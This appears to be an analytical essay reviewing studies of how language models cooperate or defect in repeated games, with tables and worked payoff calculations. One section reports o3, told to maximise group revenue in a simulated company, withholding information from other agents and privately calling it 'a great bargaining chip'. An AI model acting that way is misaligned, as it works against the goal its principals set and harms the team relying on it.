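| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100, 100 | 69.7, 45.8 | 66.6, 100 | 10.2, 2.2 |
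| Mistral-7B | 100, 85.3 | 100, 50.3 | 18.1, 16.6 | 44.9, 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100, 100 | 100, 97.9 | 85.2, 8.0 | 100, 98.3 |

Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate fell from 100 to 6.9 per cent in the trust game, the largest difference in the table. *The Memory Curse* uses this result as the leading example in its main text, taking it from an appendix table that lists only the game with the biggest drop for each model. In the other three games, the model cooperated every time, with or without a chain of thought.

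More typical cases are Mistral-7B in the trust game, which fell from 44.9 to 34.8 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B in the traveler's dilemma, which fell from 15.7 to 12.6. The rate was lower with reasoning in 17 pairs, the same in 7 and higher in 4. The mean change was a drop of 10 points, but the median change was a drop of less than 3, so a few very large declines account for most of the average.

Reasoning has hardly any effect in the prisoner's dilemma, the game used in most of the research on this question, when models see 80 rounds of history. Five of the seven models cooperated in every round despite reasoning at length. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate was low either way, at 20.6 per cent with reasoning and 25.3 per cent without. Its rate fell at a shorter window with reasoning, however. With 5 rounds of history, it was 36.2 per cent with reasoning and 85.4 per cent without.

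Gemma-3-12B shows the opposite effect in the public goods game. It never contributed when it answered directly, but with a chain of thought it contributed 74 per cent of the time at a window of 2 and 53 per cent at a window of 80. Liu and colleagues suggest that models without a chain of thought fall back on an "intuitive cooperative prior". If so, that prior varies a great deal from game to game.

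A drop in the cooperation rate can also make the loss in points look larger than it is. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate in the traveler's dilemma fell from 85.2 to 8.0 per cent, the second largest drop in the table, but its average score fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points a round. The average score in this game equals the lower of the two claims, so the players must mostly have claimed 4 instead of 5 when they reasoned. Gemma-3-12B lost more in the same game, falling from 5 points to 3.34. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 10 points to 4.66, not much more than permanent mutual defection would have earned.

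### Did every model stop reasoning?

OpenAI built both GPT-OSS models as reasoning models, and users can lower their reasoning effort but can't turn reasoning off. When Liu and colleagues asked these two models for only an action, the models may have left out the explanation but still reasoned before answering.

The results fit this suspicion. When the window grew from 2 to 80, the GPT-OSS models' cooperation fell by an average of 51 points when the prompt asked for a chain of thought and 50 points when it did not. For the other five models, the average drop was 17 points with the request and 1 point without it. The 1-point average is so low partly because Llama-4-Scout-17B's cooperation rate in the traveler's dilemma rose by 66 points without reasoning. Excluding that model's results in that game, the average drops were 18 and 5 points.

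On this reading, the overall averages understate the experiment's evidence that written reasoning makes models more sensitive to a long history. Two models probably reasoned in both conditions, which makes their comparison weak, and the contrast is large among the five that could actually play without reasoning. But one of those five, Llama-3.3-70B, never defected without reasoning at these windows, so it had no defections to respond to.

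Each condition had only three runs, so chance could have affected the averages a lot. Without reasoning, Mistral-7B's average in the trust game was 1.5 per cent at a window of 10 and 72.8 per cent at a window of 40, where the standard deviation between runs was 38.5 points. Llama-4-Scout-17B's 66.6 per cent in the traveler's dilemma looks like the average of two runs near 100 per cent and one near zero, but its average score of 4.33 points fits one run near 100 per cent and two near zero.

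Reasoning models swung as widely in some games, although Liu and colleagues take swings of this kind as a sign of play without reasoning. In the traveler's dilemma at a window of 40, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2 per cent with a chain of thought, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points.

### When there is no history to list

The gap between the two conditions was widest at a window of zero, where the models could see no past moves. The average cooperation rate was 23 per cent with a chain of thought and 52 per cent without. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models cooperated less with a chain of thought, and their average rate fell from 97 to 43 per cent. In the trust game, almost no model cooperated in either condition.

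A list of the partner's past defections can't have caused this gap. The gap disappeared when the models could see two past rounds, and about a third of it returned when they could see 80. Reasoning therefore seems to reduce cooperation in at least two ways, one of which requires no history. For example, a model that works out the payoffs of a single round will find that it scores more by defecting.

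That conclusion may even be right at a window of zero, where neither player can see past moves and so neither can reward or punish them. A player then loses nothing later by defecting now. But the prompt still stated that the other player would see each action in future rounds. Taken at face value, this gave a model a reason to cooperate, unless it assumed that the other player couldn't see past moves either.

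Some of the reasoning was unsound. In a zero-window trust game, Gemma-3-12B wrote that cooperating "guarantees a modest payoff (10 points)", though it would have earned only 2 if its partner defected. It then defected, citing the need to limit risk, even though a guaranteed 10 points would have been the safer choice.

The direct answers don't look like a settled policy either. Without a chain of thought, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B never cooperated in the trust game at a window of zero and always cooperated at a window of 1. Their first moves must have differed between the two windows, even though there was no history to read yet, because a single round of mutual defection in 500 would have lowered the cooperation rate at a window of 1 to 99.8 per cent. Apparently a small change in the wording of the prompt reversed their choices.

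### From listing defections to repeating them

In Liu and colleagues' explanation of the effect of long windows, a model occasionally defects, its partner retaliates, and both moves enter the record. With a window of 2, the moves drop out of the prompt after two rounds, which in effect forces the models to forgive. With a window of 80, they stay for 80 rounds, and each new retaliation adds another defection to the record.

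A model asked for a chain of thought goes over this record before it chooses. Liu and colleagues write that chains of thought "often devote additional space to enumerating past defections", which may make it easier to justify another defection. A model that answers directly has the same kind of record in its prompt but doesn't write out reasons to retaliate.

Some of the printed examples fit this. In the third round of a trust game with a window of 2, Gemma-3-12B responded to a defection by switching to cooperation, reasoning that this would break the pattern and might improve its long-term average. In round 256 of a game with a window of 80, it noted that its partner kept defecting and decided to "maintain the mirroring strategy". Its partner was another copy of Gemma-3-12B, and if both copies mirror each other's defections, neither will restore cooperation.

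GPT-OSS-20B reached a similar deadlock in a public goods game with a window of 20. Its rule was to "only switch to A0 if both opponents play A0 together", where A0 means contributing. If all three players follow this rule and none is contributing, none will ever start. But at a window of 80, the model's printed reasoning in round 500 only repeated the previous round's result, which is too little reasoning to blame its behavior on deliberation.

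The word counts only partly support the account. Liu and colleagues counted defensive words such as "betray", "risk" and "retaliate", and cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual", in the chains of thought of five models. Defensive words were about as common with a window of 80 as with a window of 2. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, cooperative words fell by 57 per cent, from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand. Long histories therefore seem to go with less thought about mutual benefit, but no more talk of betrayal. These counts would not include a bare list of A1 moves, so they don't rule out that the models list defections.

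Mentioning defection isn't enough to cause retaliation. At a window of 80, some models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, mentioned defection in up to about 90 per cent of their chains of thought and still cooperated at high rates. In the pairs of model and game that kept cooperating, forward-looking terms made up 50 per cent of the forward-looking and history-following terms that Liu and colleagues counted, compared with 34 per cent in the other pairs. But the forward-looking list contains phrases like "maintain cooperation", which a model that has decided to cooperate will naturally write.

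### What happens when the record changes

Self-play makes it hard to separate the effect of reasoning about a record from the effect of the record itself. In the long-window trust game, Llama-3.3-70B never defected without a chain of thought, so its record contained only cooperation, while with a chain of thought the record was mostly defection. The two conditions therefore differed in the record the model was given as well as in whether it reasoned in writing.

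In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the window at 80 rounds but replaced all but the most recent real rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table compares the resulting cooperation rates in the trust game with the ordinary rates at windows of 80 and 2. All conditions used a chain of thought.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real | 40 invented and 40 real | Window of 2 |
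|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 10.6% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 13.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 31.6% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 87.9% | 11.6% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 28.5% | 37.8% |

The length of the history stayed the same, so a long prompt alone can't explain the collapse. All five models also cooperated more with 78 invented rounds than with a window of 2, so a long record can help if it is a good one. Most of the gain disappeared once half of the record was real.

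In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues also tested the models with invented histories that mixed the highest and lowest claims in proportions based on real play. With only two real rounds left, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1 per cent of the time with the mixed history and 41.8 per cent with a purely cooperative one. Mistral-7B cooperated 28.8 and 52.4 per cent of the time, respectively. The other three models cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time with either history.

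These results show that the content of the record affects cooperation, but they don't show that reasoning about the record reduces it. Any player that reciprocates will cooperate more when its partner appears to have cooperated 78 times. To test the role of reasoning, Liu and colleagues would have to give the same invented histories to models that answer directly, but they report no such condition.

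*Coopshift* provides some further evidence, again only from models that give a rationale first. It either showed models real records from public goods games or hid them. When the prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, showing the records lowered contributions by an average of 16 points in models fine-tuned on demonstrations and 22 points in those with further training. When the prompt described the round as the last, contributions still fell by 16 and 12 points respectively. Calculating future payoffs can't explain the last-round drop, because no later rounds follow, but retaliation could. The effect varied widely between model families.

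The base models in *Coopshift* also gave a rationale before choosing, but on average a longer window hardly affected them. Writing before acting evidently doesn't produce the memory curse in every model. This comparison also has a weakness. Three of the seven base models contributed at least 98 per cent of the time in the long-window public goods games at every payoff tested, and models that ignore the payoffs may well ignore the history too.

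### Short memories against long ones

If long records cause the retaliation, a player with a long window should cooperate less than a partner with a short one in the same game. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving some copies of the same model a window of 2 and others a window of 80. All the copies used a chain of thought.

In the trust game, the player with the long window cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Llama-4-Scout-17B had the biggest gap, with 32.3 per cent cooperation under the short window and 4.2 per cent under the long one. But the first player always had the short window and the second player the long one, and these roles have different payoffs. The first player loses 2 points by cooperating with a defector and the second loses 4, so the second player might have cooperated less even with equal windows.

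The public goods game avoids this problem because all its players have the same payoffs. The table shows how often each player contributed in groups of one short-window player and two long-window players.

| Model | Short window | Long window |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.9% | 58.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6% | 48.8% |

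Two models show the expected gap clearly, and Gemma-3-12B shows a small one. Liu and colleagues also describe distrust spreading from long-window players to the rest of the group. This fits Mistral-7B, whose groups cooperated less with each long-window player added, falling from 76.3 to 50.8 per cent. It doesn't fit Llama-4-Scout-17B, whose groups cooperated 82.6 per cent of the time with three short-window players, 90.1 per cent with two long-window players and 45.8 per cent with three long-window players.

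### Training a model to look ahead

The last experiment kept the instruction to reason but changed the kind of reasoning. Liu and colleagues collected chains of thought from six models playing the public goods game and used another model to grade them for forward-looking content, coherence and attention to the history. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 of the best, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives Mistral-7B's cooperation rates at a window of 80.

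| Game | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Before, without chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | 18.1% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% | 44.9% |

The fine-tuned model still wrote out its reasoning and had 80 rounds in view, yet it cooperated almost every time. So the kind of reasoning matters as well as the amount. In the first two games, fine-tuning only restored cooperation to its level without a chain of thought. In the other two, fine-tuning raised it far above that level, although public goods games were the only games in Mistral-7B's training. The model's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and coding barely changed.

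It is less clear whether Mistral-7B learned to look ahead or simply learned to cooperate and to write a suitable reason first. Liu and colleagues selected the training examples by their reasoning, not by the action chosen, but 98 per cent of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation.

Liu and colleagues reply that a model which had only memorised A0, the cooperative label in the public goods game, would have failed in the traveler's dilemma, where A0 is the lowest claim and A3 is cooperation. That rules out simple memorisation of the label, but not a general habit of choosing whatever is best for the group, which would transfer to all four games without any thought about future rounds. Transfer to the traveler's dilemma was also unreliable, with between 12 and 25 per cent of runs collapsing into low claims at windows of 5, 20 and 40.

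A fairer test would fine-tune a second copy on equally cooperative examples without forward-looking reasoning and compare the two, including against a scripted opponent that always defects. All the published results for the fine-tuned model come from self-play, where a model that looks ahead and a model that always cooperates would both score 100 per cent. Against permanent defection in this prisoner's dilemma, the model that always cooperates would earn nothing, while one that actually looks ahead should soon stop cooperating and earn 100 points a round.

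## Do models reason about one round instead of the whole game?

If training on forward-looking reasoning restored Mistral-7B's cooperation, perhaps other models defect because they don't consider later rounds. A model may compare only the current round's payoffs, find that defecting earns more whatever the partner does, and defect. Asking for more reasoning would then lower cooperation by making this comparison more likely.

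### The same choice calculated two ways

Suppose the payoffs are Axelrod's and the partner cooperates in this round with probability p. Cooperating earns an expected 3p points, and defecting earns an expected 5p + 1(1 − p) = 4p + 1. Defecting earns p + 1 more points whatever p is, so it is the better choice in a game of one round.

If another round follows with probability δ = 0.7, the player should compare expected totals instead. Mutual cooperation earns 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points. Always defecting against grim trigger earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for a total of 5 + 0.7/(1 − 0.7) = 7.33. The table gives the same comparison for other partners.

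| Partner's rule | Cooperating for ever | Defecting for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 10 | 7.33 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 7.33 |
| Always cooperates | 10 | 16.67 |
| Always defects | 0 | 3.33 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 5 | 10 |

The one-round calculation gives the right answer against the three strategies whose moves don't depend on what the player does, but the wrong one against grim trigger and tit-for-tat.

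Counting the later rounds is not enough to correct the mistake. A player who expects the partner to cooperate with the same probability p in every round will compare 3p/(1 − δ) from always cooperating with (4p + 1)/(1 − δ) from always defecting, and the second is larger at any δ. Cooperation can give the higher total only if the partner's later moves depend on the player's current one. A model can therefore go wrong by ignoring later rounds, or by counting them but assuming that it can't influence them.

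Predicting the partner's next move more accurately doesn't help either. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that players who predict each other's next move and choose the best reply end up close to an equilibrium of the single round, under certain assumptions about learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. Players who infer each other's strategies and plan over future rounds can sustain cooperation.

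Kang tested this with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-27B, keeping the model and the game information the same and changing only the decision procedure. In the first version, the model predicted the partner's next move and then acted. In the second, it inferred the partner's strategy, and the procedure compared possible plans by simulating later rounds. Kang reports that the simulations confirmed the theory. Because the second procedure required looking ahead, the experiment can't show whether the model would look ahead unprompted.

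### One-round calculations in reasoning traces

Jung, Oh and colleagues (*SODE*, 2026) found the one-round calculation in the reasoning of small open models. They tested three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1) and two ordinary chat models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B). The models played a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. The prompt stated the number of rounds and told the model to maximise its total score.

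In round 3 of one game, Qwen3 calculated that defecting would earn 4p + 1 points on average and cooperating 3p, where p is the probability that its partner cooperates, so it defected. In a round-14 example, it estimated from the history that its partner cooperated about half the time, calculated an average of 3 points for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating, and defected again. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the partner's probability of cooperating stays the same whatever the model does. Jung and colleagues write that reasoning models "often" calculate like this, but they print only a few examples and give no count.

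The partners in these games were four scripted opponents that did respond to the model. Each cooperated with a probability that depended on both players' last moves. The two "generous" scripts opened with cooperation and always cooperated after the model cooperated. The two "extortionate" scripts opened with defection, never cooperated after the model defected, and sometimes defected after it cooperated. The published probabilities are enough to calculate the average points per round that a player would earn over 30 rounds.

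| Partner | Cooperating every round | Defecting every round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 1.83 | 1.00 |
| Mildly extortionate | 2.45 | 1.00 |
| Mildly generous | 3.00 | 1.68 |
| Strongly generous | 3.00 | 2.31 |

Steady cooperation earns more against all four. The best reply to each of them is to cooperate in every round except the last.

Jung and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to its partner by subtracting its cooperation rate with the extortionate scripts from its rate with the generous ones. A model that always cooperated with generous partners and never with extortionate ones would score +1. Qwen3-8B scored +0.53, the DeepSeek model +0.33 and Olmo +0.02. The chat models scored close to zero: +0.07 for Gemma and −0.12 for Llama.

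A high score on this measure doesn't necessarily mean good play. A player who knew the scripts and wanted only points would score zero, because it would cooperate equally with all four. So would a player who made the one-round calculation every time and therefore never cooperated. Qwen3-8B scored +0.53, which fits neither description and looks more like reciprocity.

Another of their measures supports this. It is the rate at which a model cooperates after mutual cooperation minus the rate at which it cooperates after its partner has exploited it. Qwen3-8B scored +0.93, so it must have cooperated at least 93 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation. The one-round calculation can't have decided its move in many of those rounds, whatever its reasoning contained.

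### A one-sentence reminder

Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt to remind the models that the strategy with the best immediate payoff may not give the highest total score. Qwen3-8B's sensitivity rose from +0.53 to +0.80. It cooperated more, and more steadily, with generous partners, while its cooperation with extortionate ones still collapsed quickly. If the rate with extortionate partners stayed about the same, the rate with generous ones must have risen by about 27 percentage points. The reminder barely affected Llama, whose sensitivity went from −0.12 to −0.10.

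*SODE*'s summary table makes the improvement look larger by comparing the +0.80 from Qwen3-8B alone with a baseline of +0.29, which is the average of all three reasoning models.

The reminder gave the model no new facts, since the prompt already stated the payoffs, the number of rounds and the goal of maximising the total. Qwen3-8B was evidently able to take later rounds into account but did so less without the reminder. Jung and colleagues conclude that its failures came from how many rounds it considered, not from a lack of ability.

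The reminder may have acted as a strong hint, letting the model guess that the experimenter wanted cooperation without calculating anything about the future. Qwen3-8B didn't take it as an order to cooperate with everyone, because its cooperation collapsed with extortionate partners. But cooperating would have earned more with those partners too, so the model still hadn't worked out the whole game. The reminder seems to have made it reciprocate more consistently. A control sentence of similar length that didn't mention the total score would help to separate these explanations.

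The reminder also raised cooperation when models played one another instead of scripts, and it delayed the first defection. In this test, five copies of Qwen3-8B played ten-round games, and two of the five had instructions to keep cooperating.

Asking a model to consider its long-run interest doesn't always lead it to cooperate. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) used the same payoffs and told a model that δ was 70 per cent. They asked which action best served its "long-run interest", but reasoning still moved the model towards defection against tit-for-tat.

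Some of the results in *SODE* don't fit its broader conclusion that reasoning models suffer from "hyper-rational myopia". In single-round games with strangers, where considering only one round is correct, the reasoning models cooperated 60 per cent of the time and the chat models 20 per cent. These figures are rough because the trials included only ten such games without any information about the stranger. Still, models that reliably put the immediate payoff first would have cooperated in none of them. The reasoning models also responded more to later consequences. They cooperated about 12 percentage points more when the prompt said that future opponents would see their choice, compared with 4 points for the chat models.

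### Defection that isn't short-sighted

A model can also defect because it has thought about the whole game, for example by reasoning backward from a known last round. The models in *SODE* knew which round was last, so their defections alone don't show whether they were reasoning about one round or the whole game.

Unlike backward induction, Qwen3's printed calculations start from the current round, leave out the last one, and assume a partner who cooperates at random. Both methods favor defecting when the last round is known, but only the one-round calculation would still favor it in a game with no known end, because backward induction needs a last round to start from.

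Experimenters can make the opposite mistake and judge models by backward induction when the models had no way to use it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found this error in their own earlier work, which had treated mutual defection in every round as the rational benchmark for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and scored models' cooperation as a departure from it. They checked the software and found that every game had lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt had shown only the current round number. They withdrew the benchmark because the players didn't know when the game would end.

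In their corrected data, from 400 games among seven models in February 2026, the cooperation rate stayed between 89 and 95 per cent throughout, counting only rounds in which a model gave an actual answer. It was 94.5 per cent in the first two rounds and 89.5 per cent in rounds 11 to 15. Models that looked only at the current round would have defected from the beginning. However, the players could send each other messages before every choice, which may have made cooperation easier than in the silent games described so far.

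The original data had shown cooperation falling to 76 per cent late in the game. Most of that decline came from Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The software limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and Kimi often used them all on hidden reasoning. It returned an empty answer in 1,498 of its 1,920 turns, and the software recorded every one as a defection. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had credited Kimi with "strategic defection timing" in the first version of the study, but they have withdrawn that claim. A limit on response length can therefore make a reasoning model look uncooperative merely because it reasons at length.

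A more direct way to test for one-round reasoning is to change δ. A model that considers only one round should behave the same at any value, because δ isn't part of its calculation. The evidence is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that most models, especially the reasoning models, cooperated more in their game of giving when later rounds carried more weight. Gemini 3 Pro's switch to defection in the known last round of Affonso's games also suggests that it looks ahead. But Tewolde and colleagues found that δ made no real difference when models played the same partner repeatedly.

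Models can also consider the future and misjudge it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. A Gemini model calculated that the game would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure is 1.33, and argued that the gains from lasting cooperation outweighed those from a single successful defection. This error favoured cooperation, but with only a 25 per cent chance of another round (δ = 0.25), no threat of later defection can make cooperation the better choice under these payoffs.

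### Withholding help that costs nothing

In some experiments, models fail to cooperate even though refusing would not raise their payoff for that round. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks without limit or penalty, and they kept a copy of whatever they sent. Only the agent that submitted a task received the $10,000 for it, but the researchers prompted every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

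Sending a piece therefore left the sender's own earnings unchanged. A selfish agent that looked only at the current round would have had no reason to either send or refuse, and an agent following its instructions would have sent everything. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same selfish agent would defect, because defecting always earns more in a single round.

A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted completed 204 tasks on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65 per cent. OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the company's weaker o3-mini.

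To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated parts of the exchange. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the program's total, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. o3 reached only 15 per cent when the system made the requests and the agents had to answer them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99 per cent.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information. This is probably partly true, since o3 answered only about 62 per cent of requests. But it also submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which it already held all four pieces, although each would have earned it $10,000. Neither selfishness nor bargaining explains why it left that money uncollected. Perhaps handling incoming requests distracted the agents from their own work.

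The agents also wrote private thoughts before acting, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for set phrases. They found phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first in 39.3 per cent of o3's thoughts, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. o3 described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". In another thought, it planned to "await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", although it would still have had the information after sending it.

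A phrase search is imprecise. One of the patterns was the word "leverage", which can also just mean "use". The phrases also don't reliably identify the models that fail to share, because a model can evidently do so without writing down a reason. o3-mini reached only 17 per cent when it had to answer automatic requests, about the same as o3, but just 0.1 per cent of its thoughts contained such wording.

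Even so, o3 used terms such as "leverage", "bargaining position" and "trade" 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with about once for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the environment had no market and nothing to buy. It may have learned to bargain from training on situations in which information is scarce and giving it away weakens one's position, then applied that habit here, where it served no purpose. With ten copies of the same model, the habit would be harmful, because each would wait for the others to send first. Yadav and colleagues didn't examine o3's training, so this is a guess.

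A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent almost tripled o3's output, from 34 to 100 tasks. Much of the gain may have come from o3 finishing its own work, because the proportion of requests it answered rose only from 60 to 69 per cent, while the proportion of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45 to 77 per cent. A plain instruction to request what it needed, send what others asked for and submit ready tasks immediately raised its output by 83 per cent.

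A bargaining habit would need a different remedy from one-round reasoning. An agent that holds something back to trade later is already thinking about future rounds, so reminding it that those rounds matter might change nothing. It would need to recognise that its partners will help without a trade.

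## Why would a model defect to test its partner?

A player that thinks about future rounds may also defect to find out how its partner will respond. Such an exploratory defection can be sensible in theory, if what the player learns outweighs what it loses by defecting.

A model might defect to learn how its partner responds to defection, which mutual cooperation can't reveal. A partner that always cooperates, a tit-for-tat player and a grim-trigger player all make the same moves as long as nobody defects. The difference matters because a player can profit by defecting in every round against the unconditional cooperator, but not against the other two.

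Computer scientists studied how to test an opponent long before language models existed. In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, Carmel and Markovitch (1998) gave a program several possible models of its opponent, with a probability for each, and had it value every action by its expected long-run effect. By the same reasoning, defecting to test a partner is worthwhile when the expected long-run gain exceeds the expected loss.

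### Working out the price

With Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.7, always cooperating again earns 10 points against each of the three partners. To test its partner, the player defects in round 1, cooperates in round 2 while watching the reply, and then plays the best response to what it has learned.

An unconditional cooperator doesn't retaliate, so the player earns 5 points in round 1, 3 in round 2 and 5 in every round after that. The total is 5 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.7² × 5/(1 − 0.7) = 15.27. Tit-for-tat retaliates once, so the player earns 5, then 0, and then 3 in every round after that. The total is 5 + 0 + 0.7² × 10 = 9.90.

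After a defection, grim trigger never cooperates again. If the player recognised grim trigger in round 2 and defected from round 3 on, it would earn 5 + 0 + 0.7² × 1/(1 − 0.7) = 6.63, which is 3.37 less than steady cooperation. But the player can't tell grim trigger from tit-for-tat until round 3, because both defect in round 2. If the player cooperates again in round 3 while it finds out which one it faces, its total against grim trigger falls to 6.14.

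| Partner's rule | Steady cooperation | Test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 10 | 15.27 | +5.27 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 9.90 | −0.10 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 6.14 | −3.86 |

Suppose the player thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the partner always cooperates, an 80 per cent chance that it plays tit-for-tat and a 10 per cent chance that it plays grim trigger. The test's expected gain is 0.1 × 5.27 − 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 3.86, or about 0.06 of a point. The gain would rise to 0.11 if the player could recognise grim trigger a round earlier. With the same beliefs, defecting throughout would earn an average of only 8.27 points, so a player that hopes to exploit an unconditional cooperator does much better by testing first.

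The gain is tiny, however, and it depends on probabilities that no player could estimate very precisely. If the chance of an unconditional cooperator stays at 10 per cent, the test lowers the expected payoff once the chance of grim trigger rises above about 12 per cent. If no partner cooperates unconditionally, testing can only lower the player's payoff. In a longer game, with δ = 0.95, the same beliefs give an expected loss of about 0.66 because grim trigger's punishment lasts much longer.

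Mutual cooperation doesn't change the player's beliefs about these three rules, so a test worth making in round 6 was already worth making in round 1.

### Programs that test their opponents

Testing has worked for some programs. Carmel and Markovitch (1997) reported in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* that exploration could significantly improve the results of a program that learned models of its opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) describes PREDICTOR, a program that explores briefly, builds a model of its opponent and uses the model to predict later rounds. PREDICTOR won a simulated tournament under various settings.

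How a program interprets the reply matters as much as the test. Tester, which David Gladstein submitted to Axelrod's second tournament, defects in the first round. If the opponent ever defects, Tester "apologizes" by cooperating and then plays tit-for-tat, according to the documentation of Axelrod, a software library of strategies for the game. If the opponent never defects, Tester keeps exploiting it, up to a limit on its share of defections. Retaliation leads Tester to cooperate because it suggests that the opponent can't be exploited.

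A script called Prober responds to its test in the opposite way. It cooperates, defects and cooperates again, and if the opponent retaliates for the defection, Prober defects for the rest of the match. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* entered it in six tournaments against other scripts and language models, in which higher-scoring strategies gained copies from one phase to the next. Prober lost copies in five tournaments, and in the sixth no strategy gained or lost any.

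Prober's record against tit-for-tat helps to explain why. In matches with a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round and a limit of 30 rounds, Prober would earn about 17 points on average against tit-for-tat, while steady cooperation would earn about 29. Prober treats tit-for-tat as hostile, even though tit-for-tat would return to cooperation if Prober did. Prober also gains little from finding partners that don't retaliate, because it plays tit-for-tat with them instead of exploiting them.

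The same tournaments included a Bayesian script, which updates its beliefs about the opponent's rule after every move and plays the best response to the most likely rule. In the tournament with the newer models and a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, it grew from 2 to 7 of the 24 players, more than any other strategy. In another tournament, it cooperated 99.6 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation. A player can evidently model its partner well without often defecting to test it.

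*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test scenarios for artificial agents, advises agents not to test their partner in one of its repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The partner in that game retaliates permanently only after a second defection, so an agent that knew this could defect once without lasting harm. But the agent can't tell this partner from one that retaliates permanently after a single defection, so *Melting Pot 2.0* concludes that in practice the agent should cooperate.

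### When the partner is reasoning too

So far, only the tester has adapted. Suppose instead that both players follow tit-for-tat, except that one defects in round 1 as a test. Each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Partner | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
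| Points (tester, partner) | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

At δ = 0.7, the tester earns 5/(1 − 0.7²) = 9.80 points and the partner earns 0.7 × 9.80 = 6.86. Each would have earned 10 if neither had tested. The tester loses only 0.20 points while the partner loses 3.14, so a tester that tracks only its own score may barely detect the damage.

Either player could end the cycle by cooperating once after the other has defected. The tester in the worked example does this in round 3, which is why it earns 9.90. But both players have a reason not to forgive, because each has seen the other defect against its cooperation and cooperate against its defection. To a player that compares only moves made in the same round, the partner seems to exploit cooperation and yield to defection. If each concludes after round 2 that the other is hostile and defects from then on, the tester ends up with 6.63 points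 and the partner with 5.13.

Two players that test at the same time can do even worse. Both defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2. If each looks only at the other's move in round 2, it sees that its partner answered defection with cooperation, concludes that the partner always cooperates, and starts defecting in round 3 to exploit it. If neither reconsiders, both keep defecting and earn 4.73 points each. A reasoning model made a version of this inference in a game shown in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, where its inclination to defect surged once it believed that its partner always cooperated.

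Two copies of Tester would recover from the same opening. Both would defect in round 1 and cooperate from round 2 on, earning 8 points each, 2 fewer than if they had cooperated from the start.

Self-play also undermines the reason for testing. A test can benefit a model only if its partner may be an unconditional cooperator. A model that looks for unconditional cooperators to exploit is not one itself, so neither is its copy. If the model knew it was playing a copy of itself, it could rule out an unconditional cooperator without testing. Most experiments don't give models this information, though.

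In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, Galla (2011) found a related problem in a mathematical model of two players who learn about each other and choose among always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat. When the players estimate each other's strategy from a small sample of moves, as a language model would from a single test, their play can swing between cooperation and defection indefinitely.

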